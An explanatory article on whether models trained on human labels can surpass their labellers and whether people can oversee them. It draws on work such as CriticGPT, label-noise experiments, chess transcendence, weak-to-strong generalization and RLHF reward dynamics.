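# Capability ceilings and oversight ceilings: two different limits attributed to human-labelled training

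## What are the two limits that human labels are said to set?

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them, questions with their answers, or pairs of chatbot replies with a note of which one somebody preferred. People who write about the limits of such training tend to make two claims, often together. The first, the capability ceiling, is that a system trained on human labels cannot become better at a task than the people who supplied them. The second, the oversight ceiling, is that people can find and fix a system's mistakes only where they can tell a right answer from a wrong one or have labels that distinguish the two.

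An experiment at OpenAI bears on both limits. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, CriticGPT, to write reviews pointing out faults in code. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python planted bugs in code, then rated the reviews that models wrote of it. Trained on these ratings, CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors from the same pool, although the contractors spent around fifty minutes on a typical review.

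The team then ran the critic over answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, that happened 6% of the time. Many of the critiques in the other 76% were probably petty or false, since CriticGPT still reports nonexistent bugs at a rate that McAleese and colleagues call quite high. But some may have identified real faults that the reviewer could not follow, and the rejections alone don't show which ones. The team warns elsewhere that contractors may struggle to validate a critique when it makes obscure claims.

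### Labels and the people who supply them

A label is an answer, rating or recorded fact attached to an example and used to train or score a model. The labeller, who supplies the label, is usually a person, but researchers sometimes use a weaker model in place of a person. If a stronger model trained on the weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

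Some labels are demonstrations, which show the desired output. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the paper on DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, describes a comparison network that learned from positions in human games. The label on each position was the move the human player chose.

Other labels are judgements, which rate or compare a model's outputs. CriticGPT's contractors gave judgements, as do the raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. People usually find it faster and easier to judge an answer than to write an ideal one, and they can judge answers to questions they could not answer themselves. *Towards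 Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) bases a training and testing method on the fact that experts can often tell that one of the options is definitely wrong even when a question is outside their field.

A recorded outcome is a label based on what happened, not on what anyone thought of the output. AlphaGo Zero's main network learned partly from such labels. Each position from its games against itself was labelled with the eventual winner under the rules of Go. Outcomes can be hard to distinguish from judgements. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) contrast an expert who assesses a cake recipe in advance with a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. The eater is also giving an opinion, but it is about an actual cake, and Silver and Sutton count it as a measured consequence.

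"Human-labelled" therefore covers both what people judged and what they merely wrote down. A hospital clerk who records that a patient died in March also labels the scan taken in January, without forming any view of the scan. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, a picture of several objects has one label, and which object it names typically depends on how the picture was found. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) traces the choice to the search query that retrieved the image. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a telephone and a mouse is labelled "computer mouse", although labels for the keyboard and the telephone would also be true.

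Data can have labels without anyone labelling it. *The New Associationism* (2026) takes images with human-assigned labels as the standard case, but adds that a trivial transformation of raw data can yield labels with no annotator. In a language model's first round of training, for example, the label on a stretch of text is the word that comes next, though the text itself came from people. *Position* (2026) makes a similar point about vision models that their makers describe as unsupervised, where human supervision enters through the data and the objective that the model learns to meet.

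### What labels are for

Labels do three jobs, and the two ceilings concern different ones.

During training, a model learns patterns across many labels, so a few wrong ones need not do much harm if the labels on similar examples counteract them.

Scoring a model means comparing its answers with reference answers, which make up an answer key if they are more reliable than the labels the model trained on. Writing a good key is hard even for experts. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of very difficult mathematics problems that specialists wrote and vetted. According to a May 2026 notice on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and people would now check the flags. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows that a month later 135 problems had been corrected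 and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set. All the models' scores then rose while their ranking stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Presumably the models had been losing marks on problems where the key was wrong.

A person corrects a system by deciding whether a particular answer is right and overriding it if it is not. The EU's AI Act requires that this be possible for high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes Article 14(4) as saying that the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

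Ten thousand labelled scans may be enough to train a useful model, even if a good number of them are mislabelled. But to correct the model's reading of a new scan, a doctor needs a verdict on that particular scan, which the training labels don't provide.

### The two claims, stated precisely

The capability ceiling is the claim that a model trained on human labels cannot perform better than its labellers. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. Course notes on *AlphaGo*, the earlier Go program, state more bluntly that a network that imitates people "can only be as good as the humans it imitates". The intuition is that training rewards the model for matching what people do, so a model that matched them perfectly would play, write or diagnose exactly as they do and make the same mistakes.

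Silver and Sutton, the claim's best-known defenders, extend it from demonstrations to judgements. They argue that if a rater decides which outputs earn a reward, the model cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues, and that this usually results in an "impenetrable ceiling". They exempt rewards that come from measured consequences. Testing the claim requires choosing a task, an answer key, a measure of error and a group of labellers in advance. The claim is then that no amount of training on these labellers' demonstrations or judgements brings the model's error below theirs.

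The oversight ceiling is the claim that people can detect and correct errors only where they, or their labels, can distinguish right from wrong. McAleese and colleagues open their paper with a version of this claim, that RLHF is fundamentally limited by the human capacity to evaluate outputs correctly. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, applies the idea to everyday use. It argues that if the people in charge can judge an analysis themselves, they hardly needed the system, and that if they can't, the only real way to verify the analysis is to redo the work.

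"Can tell right from wrong" also needs pinning down. A reasonable test is whether a reviewer rejects wrong answers more often than right ones:

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{answer wrong}) > P(\text{reject} \mid \text{answer right})$$

The oversight ceiling is the claim that errors persist on questions where human reviewers can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because nothing else will expose them. A reviewer who rejects a third of the wrong answers and a third of the right ones, for example, does no better than chance. Researchers trying to raise this limit call their field scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.

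Either claim can be true of a task without the other. These cases show what each combination would look like, not how common each one is.

| Capability ceiling | Oversight ceiling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Content moderation, where the majority vote of paid raters defines the right decision |
| Holds | Fails | A Go program copies experts and plays no better than they do, while a much stronger program exposes blunders that the experts would miss |
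| Fails | Holds | A critic model finds bugs that its contractors overlook, and only those contractors can rule on its obscure claims |
| Fails | Fails | A model writes a formal proof that none of its labellers could write, and a proof-checking program tests every step |

Even in the last row, a person still has to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. A program such as Lean, which checks proofs written in a formal language, confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as typed. When Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 open problems into Lean for a new benchmark, its staff warned that the translations might still contain errors.

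### Better than which human?

A program could easily be more consistent than a tired rater, so the content-moderation row looks odd at first. Whether that makes the program better than its labellers depends on which labellers it is compared with. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four standards of comparison, and a small invented example shows how much they can differ.

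Two labellers estimate the same two lengths. Labeller A is 1 cm too high on the first and 4 cm too high on the second. Labeller B is 5 cm too high on the first and 2 cm too high on the second. Here $a$ is the true length, $h_i$ is labeller $i$'s estimate, $\bar{h}$ is the average of the estimates, $n$ is the number of labellers and $E$ is the average over questions. Error is the squared difference between an estimate and the true length, so large misses count for more.

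| Yardstick | Formula | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The average labeller | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(h_i - a)^2]$ | 11.5 |
| The labellers' averaged answer | $E[(\bar{h} - a)^2]$ | 9 |
| The best labeller | $\min_i E[(h_i - a)^2]$ | 8.5 |
| The best labeller on each question | $E[\min_i (h_i - a)^2]$ | 2.5 |

A model with an error of 5 is more accurate than A, B or the average of their answers, but less accurate than a panel in which someone always knows to give the first question to A and the second to B. Most workplaces have no such panel, so this last standard is a demanding one. Cunningham calls it "super-strong" and reserves "superhuman" for an AI that answers some question better than any human can.

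Other researchers set the limit lower, at the level of the best individual labeller. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and asked whether it could outplay every player in its data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise consider abilities beyond those of any one person.

In content moderation, a program can beat the average rater by being more consistent. It can't beat the raters' majority vote, because that vote defines the correct answer. The oversight ceiling also applies here, but it does no harm. An error is by definition a departure from the raters' verdict, so the raters can catch any error.

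### Random error and shared error

Suppose B's estimates in the example had been too low by the same amounts instead of too high. B would be just as inaccurate, but A's and B's errors would partly cancel, and the error of their averaged answer would drop from 9 to 2.5, far below that of either labeller.

Random errors are labelling mistakes that vary from one label to the next and cancel out over many labels, such as those made when a rater's attention slips or a finger hits the wrong key. Shared errors are mistakes that labellers make in the same way on the same kind of example, so collecting more labels only repeats them. If three people each get a yes-or-no question wrong one time in five, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. With five people, the figure is about 6%. But if they all get the same fifth of the questions wrong, the majority is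 wrong 20% of the time however many people vote.

Volkov and colleagues rechecked the 2012 labels of ImageNet's validation set, the part used for scoring models, and found about 12% of them incorrect. They note that majority voting reduces random errors but leaves annotators' systematic biases in place. ImageNet probably has plenty of both. For classes that only a specialist can separate, Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label beat the average of ten labels from crowd workers.

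Volkov's team corrected one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" that actually shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical to non-experts. A hundred more non-experts could well have agreed on the viper, and nothing about their agreement would have shown that they were wrong. The team identified the snake by tracing the photograph to its source, a wildlife biologist based in Utah.

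## Can a model learn more than its labellers know?

A model can surpass the people, or the weaker models, that labelled its data for any of three reasons. Labellers make some mistakes that their colleagues don't repeat, they know different things from one another, and the model may have learned a good deal before it saw their labels. But a model will probably repeat a mistake that its labellers share, as when a hundred non-experts all call a sidewinder a Saharan horned viper.

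The superhuman programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, its successor, don't show whether a model can learn more than its labellers know, because they learned from the results of games against themselves. Cunningham, who includes backgammon among the games that programs have mastered this way, doesn't count self-play as imitation because the program observes directly whether it has won. Silver and Sutton exempt such outcomes from the capability ceiling, so AlphaZero's strength is compatible with their claim. A counterexample would have to be a model that learned from demonstrations or judgements and then did better than whoever supplied them.

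### Mistakes that cancel out

Suppose that labellers answer yes-or-no questions, that each is right 70% of the time, and that they err independently of one another. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no labeller is right more than 70% of the time. The majority's accuracy rises to 83.7% with five labellers and about 98% with twenty-five.

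Many training sets have only one label per example, so the model can't take a majority vote on each example. Instead, it pools labels across similar examples. A network learning to read handwriting sees thousands of sevens, most of which look alike. If one of them is labelled "4", fitting that label would make the network worse at reading the others, so the labels on all the similar images act as votes on what the shape is.

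In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed how much more accurate a network can be than the labels it was trained on. They trained a small network on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after randomly changing some of the labels to one of the other nine digits. They made these changes once, before training, so each image had only one label throughout.

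| Labels changed | Sevens still labelled "7" | Sevens given each wrong digit | Network's error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 8.23% |

In the last row, four out of five labels are wrong, but the network is wrong on only about one image in twelve. This is possible because, as the middle columns show, "7" is still more than twice as common on sevens as any other digit. If 90% of the labels were changed, every digit would be equally common and the labels would carry no information about the image. The network's error rose sharply only once the labels were extremely unreliable.

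Bad labels are still expensive. Guan and colleagues suggest pricing them by their mutual information with the truth, which is the number of bits that a label gives about which digit the image shows. For ten equally common digits and labels that are wrong with probability $q$, it is

$$I(q) = \log_2 10 + (1-q)\log_2(1-q) + q\log_2\frac{q}{9}$$

A clean label carries 3.32 bits of information, a label that is wrong half the time carries 0.74 bits, and one that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.064 bits. About 52 labels of the last kind carry as much information as one clean label. By this measure, the 50,000 labels behind the 8.23% result carried about as much information as 1,000 clean ones.

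The same year, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, asked how much extra data a model needs to make up for noise. They kept the clean labels and added random ones. With 100 random labels for every clean one, only about 11 labels in 101 are right, compared with 10.1 if all were random, yet their best network classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy stayed above 85% with 10 random labels per clean one.

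To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each (22,000 labels in total), and 10,000 when there were 50 (510,000 in total). Training failed below the required number, and adding more data well above it helped little. Rolnick's team explains that networks learn through small adjustments averaged over batches of examples. The adjustments from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, leaving a small average adjustment in the right direction, so the network needs more examples to learn.

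In both experiments the researchers added the noise themselves. The chance of a wrong label depended at most on which digit the image showed, not on the particular image. Human labellers, by contrast, tend to mislabel badly written digits, and often make the same mistake. Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise skewed towards particular wrong digits, and the network stayed accurate until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. These results refute the capability ceiling as a general law, but they don't show how often real labellers' errors are random enough to cancel out.

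### Beating every player in the data

Chess offers a test with real human mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on transcripts of games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned to predict the next character of the transcript, without being shown a board or told the rules. To rate the models, the team played each one against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, 100 games per level. A model forfeited a game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

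The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The first therefore exceeded its limit by 500 points, and on rating scales of this kind, a player with that lead would expect to take about 19 of every 20 points. But the models played this well only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how a language model chooses among possible continuations. At temperature 1, the model draws moves in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, while near temperature 0 it almost always plays the most likely move.

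The theory behind the experiment explains why this setting matters. Suppose a model has unlimited data from $k$ players who all face the same positions equally often. If it fits that data perfectly, it learns the average of their habits, $\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is the set of probabilities with which player $i$ chooses each move. Let $R$ be the average quality of the chosen moves. Since $R$ is itself an average over moves,

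$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that samples at temperature 1 therefore plays exactly as well as its average source. This proves, for this setting, the old intuition that an imitator can't beat the best source it imitates.

Suppose three players each find the best move in some position half the time and otherwise make a blunder that the other two don't. The model learns to give the best move a probability of 50% and each of the three blunders about 17%. If it samples at temperature 1, it finds the best move half the time, as the players do. If it always plays the most likely move, it finds the best one every time. A low temperature turns the average of the players' habits into a majority vote among them. If most of the players favoured the same blunder, the model would play that blunder just as reliably.

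The gain came mostly from a few positions. Against Stockfish's lowest level, a low temperature raised the 1000-limit model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with weak players playing sensibly until one of them blunders at a critical moment. The vote is also less literal in a real game than in the theory. Almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new, so the model has to pool moves from similar positions, as the digit networks pooled labels from similar images.

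The 1500-limit model did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does. Consistent with this, they found that players' choices in common positions were less varied in the 1500-limit data. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and a small network playing without a board might also stop improving at around 1500 for reasons unrelated to the players. The team attributes even the two successes to the removal of errors, with no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised.

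In 2025 Abreu and colleagues repeated the test in a setting they fully controlled. They invented a world of people and places, gave each simulated expert a mix of true and false beliefs about it, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

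### Labellers who know different things

The theorem about averages assumes that every expert answers every kind of question equally often. In practice they don't, and a model can benefit from this unevenness without a change in sampling temperature.

Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of cryptography questions, while a cryptographer gets the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, and the other writes the rest, a model that samples from those answers will be right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$ of the time. If both write equally often about everything, the model scores 60%, the same as they do. If each writes 80% of the answers in the other's field, the model scores 42%.

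Abreu and colleagues turn this into a condition. With two experts $a$ and $b$, a model that reproduces the mixture of their answers can beat both only if

$$E\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well $a$ does on question $x$ and $g_a(x)$ is the share of the answers to $x$ that come from $a$. In words, whoever knows more about a question must also tend to write more about it. They call this skill selection, to distinguish it from the denoising that happened in the chess study. In their fictional world, experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts could together produce a model with nearly perfect accuracy, provided that there were enough of them and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Selection can therefore succeed where non-experts share a misconception, as long as they don't write about it much.

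Cunningham made the informal version of this argument in 2023, as the second of five ways an imitator might beat the people it imitates. A language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist because hydrologists write most of the text about water. By the same logic, it may answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. On topics where the people who write the most are the least accurate, as with some conspiracy theories, a model that copies the usual answer will do worse than the average person.

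The usual way to combine labels ignores who supplied them. Guan and colleagues showed that this wastes useful information, using photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, while a doctor who saw the same image again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement was therefore random, but the doctors must also have differed in skill or standards.

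The team built a network with 31 outputs, each trained to predict one doctor's grades. The network then learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor. To do this, it took images that a real doctor had graded and checked how well the other simulated doctors' combined predictions matched that grade. A simulated doctor got more weight if it was accurate and if its mistakes differed from the others'. The weighted panel beat a network trained on the doctors' average opinion. Letting the weights vary from image to image brought no further gain. The study compared ways of using the doctors' labels, so it doesn't establish that the panel was better than the best of the 31 doctors.

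In all these cases, somebody in the data knew the answer. Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which city a fictional musician was born in, and another might know who governs that city, but neither could say who governs the musician's birthplace. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. Its training data also included up to 80,000 examples of joined facts, each within a single expert's knowledge. The model was right 34% of the time when it had to join facts across experts, compared with 20% for a crude guess based on which names often appear together. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step before answering.

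That result is modest, and the improvement from writing out the step makes it easier to understand. Once the model has named the city, each half of the question is one that some expert could have answered. The hard part is making the connection in a single step, where the model was wrong about two times in three. Cunningham calls the general idea interpolation, and gives the example of translating between two languages when no living person speaks both.

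Labellers can also know more than they can use when writing, because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Cunningham calls this tacit knowledge, and cites OpenAI work in which a model was trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The model learned from the ratings what people like, and training then searched for text that scored well, which a writer short of time doesn't do. The comparison is imperfect because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters rewarded. The model did write better than people, but by people's own standard of a good summary.

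### Labels that bring out what a model already knows

The networks that read digits began with random settings and learned everything from their labels. Language models are first pretrained to predict large amounts of text, and only then trained on labels for a particular task. Training such a model on a few thousand labelled answers may teach it which of its existing abilities to use.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model more capable than they are. They had no such model, so they used a weaker model in place of the people. First they trained a small model on correct labels for a task. They then had it label new examples and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see what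 it could do with good supervision.

To compare the three, they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, its student scores 70%, and the larger model scores 80% when trained on true labels, the PGR is 50%. The PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would have with true labels.

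On 22 language tasks converted into two-way choices, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. Recovery was lower with the smallest supervisors, and the median PGR was about 25% when the supervisor and student differed most in size. The team then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for keeping answers it was confident of, even if the weak label disagreed. This raised the median to nearly 80%, though it didn't help on every task and slightly hurt some of the smaller students.

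Other tasks went less well. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as strong as they were, and close to nothing when it was tiny. It helped to work up in stages, with each model labelling for a somewhat larger one. Students did worst at reward modelling, which means predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person would prefer. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there, and hardly ever more than 20%. Extra training on the conversations, without any ratings, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Reward modelling is also the task closest to how companies train chatbots, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models.

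There is good evidence that training on weak labels drew on knowledge the larger model already had. The team fitted a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to the model's internal activity to test how easily the right answer could be read from it. Before the model had any training on the task, the probe was right 72% of the time. After the model had trained on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, against 82% for a model fully trained on true labels. Training on the weak labels, despite their errors, had made the correct answer easier to find inside the model. For the largest models, putting a few correctly labelled examples in the prompt did about as well as training on weak labels without the confidence term.

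Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must also have copied some of the mistakes. Training for longer made this worse, even within a single pass through the data. Larger students copied less than smaller ones, although a larger network should be able to memorize errors more easily.

The student outperformed the small model that labelled its data, but it had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who knew more than that model. Some of the tasks were school-level science questions, and GPT-4's training data almost certainly included similar questions with their answers. The experiment shows that a model can outperform the supplier of its task labels, but it is weaker evidence that a model can surpass everyone whose work it has learned from.

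Burns and colleagues recognized the problem and ran a version of the experiment that avoids it. The student was DINO, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A simple classifier on top of DINO, trained on AlexNet's labels, recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap. DINO's earlier training can't have included the answers, so it must have learned from the images alone to tell the objects apart, and AlexNet's flawed labels were enough to attach names to them.

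In a hypothetical of Cunningham's, a language model trained on centuries of astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. It might still answer as an astronomer would, and be wrong, when asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but use the cycle and be right when asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". The capability ceiling doesn't strictly apply here, because the records are of outcomes. But the example illustrates why labels that contain no new knowledge can still improve a model's answers, since the model may not use its best knowledge when someone asks it a question.

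### How a student gets past its supervisor

Burns's team showed that students surpass their supervisors, but the team could not say precisely why. Much of the theory since then is about what a student needs to surpass its supervisor, and the proposals differ on whether pretraining is essential.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the effect throughout pretraining in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used versions of two language models saved at successive points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each version on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model to predict which replies people would consider helpful or harmless. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did worse than the model that supplied their labels. Later versions did better than it, until their accuracy fluctuated around a plateau.

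Their mathematical model has the same shape. Treat the right answer as a direction in a space with very many dimensions. Pretraining starts the student off somewhere near this direction, and training on weak labels pulls it closer. After $T$ steps, the student's expected squared distance from the right direction is at most about

$$c_T\,D_0 + (1 - c_T)\,D_\infty, \qquad D_\infty = \frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

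Here $D_0$ reflects the starting distance, and $c_T$ is a weight that begins at 1 and shrinks during training. The limit $D_\infty$ has two parts. One is random variation from the training process, which depends on the step size $\delta$ and the noise in each step, $G$. The other grows with the square of the supervisor's systematic bias, $\phi$. In both parts, $\mu$ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. More training reduces the effect of a poor start, but it doesn't remove the supervisor's systematic errors from the limit.

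In simulations, the student quickly overtook its supervisor if it started close enough, and failed if it started too far away. With very long training, the successful students drifted back towards the supervisor's level. For the difficult targets that Yao and colleagues analysed, a randomly initialised student learns almost nothing even from perfect labels. They present this as an account of language models, and acknowledge that other kinds of student can succeed without pretraining.

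Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examine what the weak labels contribute. Their student is a two-layer network whose pretraining has narrowed each task to a small region of possibilities, and the supervisor's labels identify which one is right. The number of examples the student needs depends on the size of that region, not of the whole space, so it can learn the task from far fewer examples than the supervisor needed while keeping its other skills. However, the student is only guaranteed to reach roughly the supervisor's level of error. The result therefore explains how a flawed supervisor can bring out an ability, but not how the student becomes better at the task than the supervisor.

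It turns out that a student can also win with no pretraining and no extra capacity. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, take a teacher and a student that are both plain linear models with $p$ coefficients. The teacher learns from noisy data and then labels $m$ new inputs. The student fits these labels exactly, using the smallest coefficients that will do so. If $m$ is at least $p$, the labels determine every coefficient and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. If $m$ is smaller, it recovers only a part:

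$$\hat\beta_S = P\,\hat\beta_T$$

where $\hat\beta_T$ and $\hat\beta_S$ are the two sets of coefficients and $P$ keeps only what the $m$ inputs could show. What it drops comes disproportionately from directions in which the inputs hardly vary. The teacher had little to go on in those directions, so its coefficients there are largely noise. The student loses some of the teacher's knowledge and more of its error, and can come out ahead.

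With too few labels, the student loses too much of the teacher's knowledge. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, it loses knowledge and error in the same proportion and gains nothing. Between these failures, the student often beats the teacher over a range of $m$, and sometimes over two separate ranges. Zeinalpour and Najafi call whatever limits the student in this way an active bottleneck. When they give the student more features than the teacher, either the number of labels or the number of features can be the bottleneck.

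This is the opposite of the result in the digit experiments, where more labels could only help because their mistakes were independent. A single fixed teacher repeats its mistakes, so a student with enough of its labels learns those too. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large 2025 study of language models that learned from other models' outputs, in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. Stopping the training early can have a similar effect to limiting the labels. In the networks that *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses, the student learns the simpler parts of the teacher's answers first, so a well-timed stop leaves out the more complicated parts, where many of the mistakes are.

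Another option is to discard labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate from the weak teacher's internal activity whether each of the teacher's answers is correct. They then train the student on only the most trusted labels. In one test on multiple-choice questions, a teacher that averaged 43.1% labelled the data for OLMo2-13B, a much larger model. The student scored 74.7% when trained on a random selection of the teacher's labels and 80.9% when trained on the trusted ones, almost the same as the 81.2% it reached with true labels. Across eight such pairings, the trusted labels matched true labels within the margin of error in five and did better in one.

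The student scored 73.8% before training on any of these labels, so by the PGR formula it had already "recovered" 81% of the gap between its teacher and the same student model trained on true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the student's starting score. By this stricter measure, the random selection of weak labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement, and the trusted labels recovered 96%.

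The method also needs some true labels, because the network that judges trust must be trained on questions with known answers, though these can come from a different test. The network transferred well from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, and from ordinary mathematics problems to harder competition ones, but it lost much of its accuracy when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

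## When do human labels limit what is learned?

Pooling labels removes the mistakes that labellers don't share, but not those that most of them make. The best argument for the capability ceiling starts from these shared mistakes. It is stronger when a model trains on people's judgements as its reward, because training then pushes the model to find whatever they approve of, including what they approve of by mistake.

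### When the common answer is wrong

Suppose a model has unlimited labels, fits them perfectly and always gives its most likely answer. On each kind of question $x$, it will answer

$$f(x) = \arg\max_y P(\text{label} = y \mid x)$$

which is the most common label for questions of that kind. The model is right wherever the most common label is right, and wrong everywhere else.

Pooling can therefore make a model less accurate than the average person it learned from. Suppose 70% of questions are easy, and labellers get them right 90% of the time. On the other 30%, six labellers in ten share a misconception and answer wrongly, while the other four answer correctly. The average labeller scores $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 75\%$. The model gives the majority answer, so it gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, and scores 70%.

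Rolnick and colleagues skewed their label noise towards particular wrong digits and found that networks still learned the right digit when its label had only a small lead over the wrong one. The result changed little when the favoured wrong digit was one that networks easily confuse with the right one. But if the two labels were tied, a network could not work out from them which digit was correct, and if the wrong label were ahead, a network that fitted the labels well would learn the wrong digit.

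Burns and colleagues, whose students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, also ran a small experiment that separates systematic errors from random ones. The student was a simple classifier that read a language model's internal representation of science questions. Its supervisor was the same sort of classifier, restricted to part of that representation, so the student could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made. Trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the team instead used true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's labels, the student reached only about the supervisor's own accuracy, because it filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

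### When approval is the reward

Silver and Sutton's argument about judgements depends on how training uses them, not on how many raters there are or how careful they are.

Take one of their examples, an assistant that gives health advice. It can suggest a conventional exercise plan, $A$, or an unusual one, $B$, which would in fact work better. An expert reads each suggestion and scores it without waiting to see what happens to the patient. Training makes high-scoring suggestions more frequent, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model's original behaviour. The behaviour that best balances the two satisfies

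$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{J(B) - J(A)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of each suggestion before and after training, $J$ is the expert's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. How well the plans work appears nowhere in the formula, so it can affect training only through $J$. If the model starts out suggesting $B$ 10% of the time, the expert scores $B$ one point below $A$, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then $B$'s share falls to about 1.5%. A weaker penalty pushes it lower still. Nor does exploration help. The model may hit on the better plan many times, and each time the expert's score makes it less likely to suggest that plan again.

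Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to whole ways of thinking. They suggest that a model trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and that one trained on those of 300 years ago might have used Newtonian terms. People got past each stage by running experiments, whose results could contradict the experts.

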